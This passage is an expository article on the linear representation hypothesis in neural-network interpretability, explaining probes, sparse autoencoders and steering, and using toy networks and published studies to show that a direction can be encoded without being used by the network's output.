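# Limits of the linear representation hypothesis: what it leaves out about a network's function and its inputs

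## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a cat. Much of the practical work in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what goes on inside a trained network, assumes the hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

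Critics object that a direction can be present in a network's activations without affecting the network's output, and that a direction deep inside a network is hard to translate into a statement about inputs. How strong each objection is depends on the version of the hypothesis, because researchers have used the same name for several different claims.

### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes its output in stages, or layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

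$$h_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{\text{in}} + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t).$$

The multiply-and-add step is an affine map. Composing affine maps only gives another affine map, so a deep network needs the nonlinear steps between them to compute anything complicated. Each entry of the output list belongs to one unit, or neuron.

A layer's activation for an input is the full list of numbers it produces for that input. If the layer has $d$ units, the activation is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction is a vector in this space, ignoring its length. Each unit's axis is a direction, and so is any weighted sum of units, such as twice unit 3 minus unit 7.

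A language model works the same way, but at the end it also compares the last layer's activation with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. It then turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next word.

### The hypothesis in its 2022 form

The current use of the term goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who studied small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. They call a representation linear if each feature $f_i$ has its own direction $W_i$. When several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

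$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Suppose a layer has three units. The direction for "red" is (1, 0, 1), and the direction for "square" is (0, 1, 1). A picture that is red with strength 2 and square with strength 1 then has the activation (2, 1, 3).

Elhage and colleagues note that only the step from features to activations is linear, while the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, whether a picture contains a cat cannot be determined from a weighted sum of pixel values, and a network needs many layers to compute it. The hypothesis describes the format in which a layer holds the answer once earlier layers have computed it, not how the answer relates to the pixels.

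The sum can also contain more directions than the layer has units. A high-dimensional space has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, and features interfere only slightly if just a few are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and it is why researchers look for directions in general instead of inspecting units one by one.

The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions, none of which refers to the network's output: any function of the input, any property humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They tentatively prefer the last.

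### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and, keeping the network fixed, fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the sign of $w^\top h + b$ matches the label. High accuracy on new inputs shows that a linear readout can recover the feature from the activations, provided that the probe has not memorised which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check for memorisation, a control task in which the labels for each word are random. A probe that also does well on this task is memorising the labels.

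A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results to give $\hat h$. In the standard version, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training minimises the average of

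$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the inputs for which a given strength is high and try to name what those inputs have in common.

Steering is an intervention in which the researcher replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ is a scalar, and then runs the remaining layers on the result. A simple way to get $v$ is to subtract the average activation for one kind of input from the average for another. If the output changes in the expected way, the later layers respond to that direction.

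### Why the hypothesis is popular

There are three good reasons to expect linear representations. First, Elhage and colleagues point out that a layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step if its weights line up with the feature's direction. Retrieving a feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers. Second, the most obvious computations produce directions, since a unit whose weights match a template responds more strongly the more closely the input fits that template. Third, a network that has learned how to treat a direction can treat it the same way in inputs far from its training data.

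There is also strong experimental evidence for the hypothesis. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in language networks' word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, reports that Marks and Tegmark identified a "truth direction", using a simple linear probe that separates true from false statements across a range of topics and datasets. In the best-known success of SAEs, recounted by Lee and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the feature's strength, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge. They had both detected a feature and shown that it affects the output, and the first criticism is compatible with such cases.

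### All features, or some

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) noted that the usual one-line statement of the hypothesis can mean two things. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are linear directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith regarded the weak form as well supported. He regarded the strong form as speculative, because confirming that a network uses linear directions, however many, doesn't show what else it does.

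Experimental evidence also counts against the strong form. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which no single direction can capture. Barez and colleagues now describe the hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings rather than a universal law. Smith has since written that his argument was correct and that it anticipated a shift in how people think about SAEs.

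Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form, by contrast, is hard to falsify, because anyone can answer a counterexample by saying that the feature is not one of the "some" the hypothesis covers. They also object to using the weak form to justify linear methods in general, because evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models.

### Three senses of "linear"

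Even for a single feature, "linear representation" is ambiguous. Veitch (2023), in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, recalled that he had set out to learn whether this piece of folk wisdom was true and soon turned to the question of what it meant. With two co-authors he distinguished three senses (Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*):

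- Subspace: pairs that differ only in the feature all differ along the same direction, so that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read off the feature's value.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the feature and leaves other features alone.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) illustrates the subspace sense with pictures that have a shape $s$ (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and a colour $c$ (+1 for red, −1 for blue). For shape to have its own direction in this sense, turning a circle into a square must move the activation in the same direction whether the picture is red or blue. This condition holds if the activation is $s\,u + c\,v$ for fixed vectors $u$ and $v$, because the change is always $2u$. If the activation also includes a term $s\,c\,w$, with $w$ pointing in a third direction, the change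 is $2(u+w)$ for red pictures and $2(u-w)$ for blue ones, so shape no longer has its own direction.

Park and colleagues proved that the three senses are connected at the point where a language model chooses its next word. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the final activation on a text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ for the stored vector of a word $y$. The model's probabilities satisfy

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big).$$

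Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", take the logarithm, and everything else cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

If the subspace sense holds for gender, the difference in brackets is a positive multiple of one gender direction, so that direction works as a probe for which of the two words the model favours. A companion theorem shows that adding a suitable steering vector to $\lambda(x)$ raises the odds of the female word over the male one without disturbing features that can vary independently of gender, such as the language of the text. The probe's direction lies in the space of words, while the steering vector lies in the space of contexts. To match them, Park and colleagues need the causal inner product, a measure of angle chosen so that independently variable features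 are perpendicular.

They tested this on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. They found a common direction in the word vectors for 26 of 27 concepts; the exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Steering the model along the male-to-female direction on the text "Long live the" changed the most probable next word from "king" to "queen", and "king" eventually fell out of the top five.

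The theorems cover only the last layer, because the derivation requires $\lambda(x)$ to be multiplied directly with the word vectors. At any earlier layer, more nonlinear layers lie in between, and the cancellation fails. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. Yet according to Lee and colleagues, experiments find clear linear structure and effective steering most consistently in those layers, and nobody has fully explained why. The restriction also matters for the first criticism, because the output depends by construction on a direction built from differences between word vectors, but may not depend on one that a probe finds in a middle layer.

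### Representing a feature and reading it

Even the first two senses are not equivalent outside the last layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of representation vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength, as in the formula of Elhage and colleagues. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength, up to a small error.

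A feature's representation vector and probe vector can point in different directions. For example, suppose that in a layer with two units, "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A text with cat strength 2 and happy strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). Projecting this activation onto the representation vector of "cat" gives 5 instead of 2, because part of "happy" lies along the same axis. The probe vector (1, −1) gives the correct value, 5 − 3 = 2, because it is perpendicular to the representation vector of "happy".

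Accessibility also requires more units than the first property. Suppose there are $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. If any decoding procedure is allowed, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ units are enough to store them. Garg and colleagues prove that with linear readouts the requirement grows roughly with $k^2$ instead of $k$. In both cases the number of features can be exponential in the number of units, which supports the idea of superposition, but the first property does not guarantee accessibility.

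The phrase "the direction of a feature" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean either the vector added to activations or the vector used to read the feature from them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* using changes of coordinates. If the first coordinate of the activation space doubles, the first entry of a steering vector must double too, while the first entry of a probe must halve to keep its readings the same. The two are different mathematical objects, even though software stores both as lists of $d$ numbers.

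### Forming a representation and using it

Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable version of the hypothesis must specify a model $M$, a layer $l$, a feature $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs. Each of these can affect the result. For example, GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogy tests and below 30% on a larger one. Whether a model trained on the board game Othello looks linear depends on how the researcher labels the discs.

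Their proposed definition has two parts. The first concerns formation, the step from input to activation. Let $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ be the activation at layer $l$ for input $x$, let $y_f(x)$ be the true value of the feature, and let $\ell_f$ be a measure of error with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature is linearly represented if there are a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal D}\Big[\, \ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big) \Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

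This means some linear readout, or probe, recovers the feature with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. If $\ell_f$ is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise, the left side is one minus the probe's accuracy, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ requires at least 95% accuracy.

The second part concerns whether the model uses a representation to produce its output. The model uses a representation that meets the first condition if a specified intervention on it, such as adding a steering vector, changes the output in the way that a real change in the feature would.

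In these terms, a layer encodes a feature when the first condition holds, and the network uses the feature when the second holds as well. The inequality doesn't involve anything after layer $l$, so replacing all the later layers would not change whether it holds. Smith's strong and weak forms are both about features that networks use, so read literally they require both conditions, and a successful probe alone establishes neither form. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, define a feature as a characteristic that the network both extracts and uses to form its output, and they call a feature spurious if the network extracts it without using it. They object that the LRH decouples feature directions from the map between inputs and outputs.

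The first criticism is that a layer can encode a feature along a direction that the network's output doesn't depend on, so a claim about the network's directions can be true without describing the function it computes. The second is that the projection onto a direction is a linear function of the activation, but the activation is a nonlinear function of the input. Even a direction the network uses therefore doesn't by itself identify a definite property of inputs.

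## How a network can encode a direction that its output ignores

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how the first criticism arises. Its inputs are again pictures with a shape $s$ and a colour $c$, each +1 or −1 (red is +1), and all four combinations are equally common. One hidden unit carries the shape, the other carries the colour, and the output copies the first:

$$h = (s, c), \qquad y = 1\cdot h_1 + 0\cdot h_2 = s.$$

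A linear probe with weights (0, 1) gives the right colour for every picture. Colour also has its own direction in the subspace sense, because turning a blue picture red always moves the activation by (0, 2). But steering along that direction turns $h$ into $(s, c + \alpha)$, and the output stays at $s$ however large $\alpha$ is, so the network does not use the colour that the layer encodes.

A network's output can ignore many directions in a layer. If the output is $v^\top h$, where $h$ is the layer's activation, adding $\alpha u$ to $h$ changes the output by $\alpha\, v^\top u$, which is zero for every $u$ perpendicular to $v$. A yes-or-no classifier that reads a layer of 4,096 units linearly therefore ignores a 4,095-dimensional space of directions. The earlier layers determine whether these directions encode anything interesting.

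Training does not necessarily clear them out. Suppose the colour unit computes $w^\top x$ from the input $x$ and feeds the output with weight $v_2$. The gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\; v_2\; x.$$

Once $v_2$ reaches zero, this gradient is also zero, so training on the task alone leaves $w$ unchanged and the unit still encodes colour. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of all weights, would slowly shrink $w$.

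### Separable and still unused

Walker and colleagues state the general relation between encoding and use in their Lemma 3.1. Take two sets of inputs that differ in some characteristic, such as red pictures and blue ones. The two sets can have consistently different influences on a ReLU network's output only if, at some layer, a hyperplane (the flat set of points where $w^\top h + b = 0$) separates their activations. This means that a linear probe at that layer could tell the two sets apart without mistakes. Such separation does not guarantee that the sets influence the output differently.

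The "not sufficient" half is correct, as the shape-and-colour network proves. Its later layers merge two separated groups by giving the colour unit zero weight. A large negative offset can have the same effect. For example, if a unit in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - 5)$, its value is zero for both red and blue pictures. Steering along the colour direction never changes the output when the weight is zero, but with the offset, a push of more than 4 switches the unit on for red pictures. The output may then respond to an artificial change even though it never responds to the colour of an actual picture.

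### Is separation necessary?

The other half of the lemma is less secure because its proof assumes that if two sets influence the output differently, their activation patterns must differ. An input's activation pattern is the list of ReLU units that are active for it. Inputs with the same pattern lie in one linear region, where the network acts as a single affine map. From the difference in patterns, the proof infers that some unit is active for one set and inactive for the other. The boundary between active and inactive is a hyperplane in the layer that feeds the unit, so this hyperplane would separate the two sets.

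The first step fails because an affine map need not be constant. In the one-unit network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the inputs 1 and 3 have the same activation pattern but different outputs. These two inputs are still easy to separate, so the lemma's conclusion holds here, but it may not hold for a slightly larger network.

Let the input be three bits $a$, $b$ and $g$, each 0 or 1, and let $S = a + b + g$ be their sum. The network has three hidden units and one output:

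$$h_0 = S, \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(S-1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(S-2), \qquad y = h_0 - 2h_1 + 2h_2.$$

| $S$ | $(h_0, h_1, h_2)$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 1 |

The output $y$ is the parity of the input, which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The "exclusive or" of $a$ and $b$, written $a \oplus b$, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so $y = (a \oplus b) \oplus g$. For any fixed $g$, flipping $a \oplus b$ always flips the output, so the output depends on $a \oplus b$ as strongly as it could on anything.

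No linear probe can read $a \oplus b$ at any layer. At the input, with $g = 0$, a probe would have to give positive scores to $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and negative scores to $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The first two scores add up to $w_a + w_b + 2t$, where $t$ is the offset, and so do the other two, so the same number would have to be both positive and negative. At the hidden layer, the inputs $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ both have $S = 1$ and therefore identical activations and outputs, although $a \oplus b$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Even a nonlinear probe cannot tell them apart, and the best possible probe is right on six of the eight inputs.

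Walker and colleagues would probably reply that the lemma covers only *consistently* different influences. Changing $a \oplus b$ from 0 to 1 raises the output when $g = 0$ and lowers it when $g = 1$. The output is 1 for half the inputs with $a \oplus b = 1$ and for half the inputs with $a \oplus b = 0$. The influence is not consistent, so the lemma does not apply.

The reply works, and the proof is simpler for a network with a single output. Suppose the output is above some threshold $\tau$ for every input in the first set and below it for every input in the second. The output is an affine function of the last hidden layer, $y = v^\top h + b$, so the hyperplane $v^\top h + b = \tau$ separates the two sets in that layer. This proof doesn't use activation patterns. In the parity network, $h_0 - 2h_1 + 2h_2 = 1/2$ separates odd inputs from even ones, although no single unit is active for exactly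 the odd ones.

However, "consistently different" has to mean "on opposite sides of a threshold", not just that the two sets never share an output. For example, the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$ gives 1 when $a \oplus b = 1$ and 0 or 2 otherwise, but no hyperplane at any layer separates the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0 or 2.

Read this way, the lemma covers only properties that always raise the output or always lower it, whatever the rest of the input. The effect of many properties depends on the rest of the input. For example, the word "not" should lower a film review's score before "good" and raise it before "bad". A list of linearly encoded features can therefore include a colour that the output ignores and omit a property on which the output depends. The omission is milder in the parity network, because the hidden layer encodes $S$ along a direction and $S$ completely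 explains the output. The network computes parity by counting, without computing $a \oplus b$ as an intermediate step. If features are variables of the computation, a list of features under the LRH need not include $a \oplus b$.

### Colour in trained networks

Walker and colleagues tested whether trained networks also keep a useless property, using FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. They gave each picture one of ten colours and varied the correlation between colour and class over six levels, from colours that identified the class to random colours. At each level, they trained five networks to recognise the class. Every network had three convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns, followed by a two-layer classifier. They trained a linear probe to predict the colour from the classifier's input.

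The probe could decode the colour at every level, including the one where colour was random and could not help with the task. Its success therefore did not show whether the colour mattered. The same was true of the shape-and-colour network, but here the weights came from ordinary training.

The result is limited partly because colour is easy to read from the pixels of a picture, so the convolutional layers only had to preserve it, not compute it. The design also doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores colour. When the colour is random, it carries no information about the class, but a trained classifier may still respond to it a little, and only changing the colour and watching the output would rule that out. The probe does show that a property can be linearly encoded at this layer without being relevant to the task.

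### Earlier work on probing

Researchers who study language models had raised the same problem before the LRH became popular. One early worry was that probes memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task to measure this, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence.

Hewitt and Liang applied it to ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. They call this difference of 26.0 points the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, because it was far better at memorising the random tags but hardly better at the real task.

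*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language, because they give "love" the same label everywhere although it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. With any control, selectivity only helps to decide whether the layer encodes a property, and a property that passes the check can still have no effect on the output.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether probe accuracy shows that a task requires the probed property. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one experiment, they used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 pairs. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help a network classify them. For comparison, they trained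 the same kinds of network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, then probed all the networks for tense on separate sentences.

The training data made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. In one type of network, which reads each sentence forwards and backwards and averages the results, the probe scored 82.79% after past-tense training and 82.93% after mixed training, where guessing would give 50%. Results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. The probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, so these figures show that the information was present, but not that it lay along a direction.

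Ravichander and colleagues traced much of the unneeded information to the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the same type of network started from random word vectors, a probe for tense reached only 61.4% accuracy, compared with 82.48% with pretrained vectors. Some information remained even with random vectors, and a synthetic task showed that networks also learn to encode irrelevant properties. The task was to detect whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden layers encoded it less well, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation.

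These experiments control what the task requires, but they don't test what the trained network uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by intervening on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They repeatedly trained a linear classifier for a property and deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's activations, until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Without any deletion, BERT was right about 94% of the time, since in this test it could see the word it was predicting.

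| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

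BERT's last layer encodes where phrases begin and end, but deleting that information did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. Deleting the coarse part of speech lowered that accuracy by 32 points, although a probe detects part of speech only slightly more accurately than phrase boundaries. The effect of deleting grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 directions and removing 738 random ones was almost as destructive. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion, but six properties are too few to detect any but a very strong correlation.

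Whether a network uses a feature can depend on the layer and on the inputs, which limits the result about phrases. Elazar and colleagues deleted the phrase boundaries at the end of the network, and they suggest that earlier layers may have already used them. In that case, the information in the last layer is left over from that earlier use. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, deleting the boundaries lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and 56.2% for phrase ends. Random deletion left it at 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively.

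### The gap in later models

The gap between encoding and use persists in larger language models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) measured both encoding and use in two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models. Their features were memberships, such as Paris being part of France or a dolphin being a cetacean. They computed a direction for each parent category and scored the directions in two ways. The decoding score is the share of new items whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. The steering score is the share of cases in which subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's makes the model prefer the new parent.

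For organisms, the four models' decoding scores were between 0.75 and 0.90, but their steering scores ranged from 0.65 in the smallest Llama model to 0.12 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose decoding score was 0.80. For research topics, no model had a steering score above 0.19. Controls ruled out the simplest artefacts. Decoding almost never succeeded with shuffled parent labels, and random directions of the same length steered Llama 3.1 8B in about 0.1% of cases, while the real ones did so in 56%. Directions that Sakata and colleagues fitted on one subject area often decoded another, but steered it much less well.

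Qwen3's low steering scores show that its output depends only weakly on the directions that this method found. Information about an organism's category must still have reached the output by some route, because Sakata and colleagues tested only facts that the models had answered correctly.

A language model's output can ignore encoded information even at the last layer, where the model compares the activation directly with its word vectors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict the right answer on trials where a model had chosen the wrong one from a set of candidates. In one setting, the probe was right 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. A wrong word had scored higher than the correct one in the model's own comparison, so the probe must have relied at least partly on directions that don't favour the correct word in the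 output.

In small transformers, researchers can see what a network does instead of using a property it encodes. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, moves information between words by attention. At each position it computes a weight for every earlier position and copies information in proportion to the weights. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers to complete nested brackets such as ([{}]). A probe could estimate the depth, which is the number of brackets still open. Removing the depth directions from the activations did not affect accuracy in the harder versions of the task. But blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one.

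The networks solved the task by looking up the matching bracket, and depth seemed to be a by-product. But in a further test, Sharma and colleagues found that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes. The networks may therefore make some use of depth without needing it, because other information serves the same purpose. If removing a direction leaves the output intact, the network does not need that direction but may still use it.

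Probes can also miss information that a network's output depends on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes transformers that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. These layers are a trained counterpart to the parity network, whose output also depends on something that no probe finds. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer.

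Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, probed 32 language models for the grammatical structure of sentences and tested whether the same models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Across the models, probe accuracy did not significantly predict overall success on the grammar test. Even when a probe recovered the relation that a test sentence depended on, such as the link between subject and verb, its success matched the model's only 40–60% of the time. This is indirect evidence about whether models use the structure that probes find, because the study compared scores without changing anything inside the models. It still counts against treating a good probe score as a measure of ability.

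### An unused direction is not always an unused feature

Suppose a probe finds a feature and steering along the probe's direction does nothing. It is tempting to conclude that the network doesn't use the feature, but this does not follow. Change the hidden layer of the shape-and-colour network to

$$h = (s + n,\; 0.01\,s), \qquad y = h_1,$$

where $n$ is random noise with variance 0.25. The first unit carries the shape to the output with some noise, and the second holds a faint but exact copy that the output ignores. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression probe, looks only for the smallest error. It finds the weights (0, 100), which recover $s$ perfectly. Steering along this direction has no effect, although the network does use shape.

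A penalty on large weights changes the probe's weights. Ridge regression adds $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$ to the sum of squared errors over $n_{\text{data}}$ examples. With $\lambda / n_{\text{data}} = 0.01$, the best weights are about (0.79, 0.21). This probe is less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.20 instead of 0, but steering along its direction changes the output.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed that the same thing happens in real models and why. They describe the activations by their principal components, perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation. The weight that a probe gives to such a direction $v$ is

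$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda / n_{\text{data}}},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the feature and the activation's coordinate along $v$, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of that coordinate. Without a penalty, the formula divides by the variance alone. A direction along which the activations hardly vary can then get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance, including one that is only sampling noise.

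They tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", probing one layer for the person's year of birth. To test a direction, they replaced one person's coordinate along it with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed accordingly. The error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe's direction, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with a ridge probe's direction and 6.4 with a direction trained specifically to steer the output. The unpenalised probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the trained one, at an angle of 85°, while the ridge probe's was within 26° of it. The layer therefore contained one direction that encodes the year of birth without affecting the output and another that does affect it.

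Testing a probe on new data does not always reveal that the network's output ignores the directions the probe found. The test did reveal this in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out prompts. But in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out data, and steering along the unpenalised probe's directions still had no effect.

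An inert probe direction shows only that the network's output ignores that direction. To show that the network does not use the feature, a researcher also has to rule out the other directions that encode it. Elazar and colleagues came closer to this with phrase boundaries, because they deleted every direction from which their classifiers could read the property.

### Storage as a defence

A defender of the LRH can accept all these findings. As Elhage and colleagues worded it, the hypothesis describes how a layer stores information and implies nothing about how later layers use it. On this reading, the unused colour direction confirms the hypothesis, because the feature is present and linear.

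The defence is right about the wording, so unused directions do not refute the LRH. For some purposes, it matters only that the network encodes the feature. A monitor that reads a feature from a model's activations works whether or not the model uses that feature, and Ravichander and colleagues point out that probing is still informative for someone who intends to build another system on top of the activations. Neuroscientists also distinguish between whether the brain encodes information and whether it uses it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object.

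However, when the LRH is read as a claim about storage, it can be true of a feature for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. For example, if the input to the shape-and-colour network is the pair $(s, c)$, the input encodes colour linearly before any layer has run.

Researchers also use the hypothesis to support more than claims about storage. When Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the LRH, by far the largest group invoked it to justify methods such as probes, SAEs and steering. Steering works only if the output depends on the direction, and an SAE explains a network's behaviour only if later layers respond to the directions in its dictionary. Neither condition follows from the storage claim. In the shape-and-colour network, that claim applies equally to shape and colour, and only the output weights show that the network is a shape detector.

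## How networks with the same function can have different directions

In the shape-and-colour network, the output ignores the colour unit, so the function puts no limit on how strongly the hidden layer carries the colour. Multiply that unit by a constant $k$:

$$h = (s,\; kc), \qquad y = h_1 = s.$$

The output is the shape for every picture and every $k$. Since $s$ and $c$ each have variance 1, the hidden layer's total variance is $1 + k^2$, and colour accounts for $k^2/(1+k^2)$ of it. The table also gives the cosine of the angle between the activations of two pictures, a common measure of how similarly a layer represents them.

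| $k$ | Colour's share of the variance | Red square and red circle | Red square and blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.8 | −0.8 |

At $k = 0$ the layer groups pictures by shape, and at $k = 3$ it mostly groups them by colour. The direction of greatest variance tracks shape in the first network and colour in the second, although the two networks give the same output for every input. The weights also determine whether there is a colour direction at all. No probe can read the colour at $k = 0$, but a linear probe reads it perfectly at any other value of $k$.

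### Inserting a matrix and undoing it

The same freedom exists in any network with two linear layers, $y = W_2 W_1 x$, whose hidden layer is $h = W_1 x$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, multiply the first layer by it, and let the second layer undo it:

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1.$$

The output is unchanged, but every activation $h$ has become $Qh$, which can be a rotated, stretched or sheared version of the original. We can also add to the first layer a matrix $N$ such that $W_2 N = 0$. The output is again unchanged, because $W_2(W_1 + N) = W_2 W_1$, so $N$ can add any linear function of the input along directions that $W_2$ maps to zero. Changing $k$ from 1 to 3 requires only a $Q$ that triples the second coordinate, but changing $k$ from 0 to 1 requires an $N$, because an invertible matrix cannot add information that the layer lacks.

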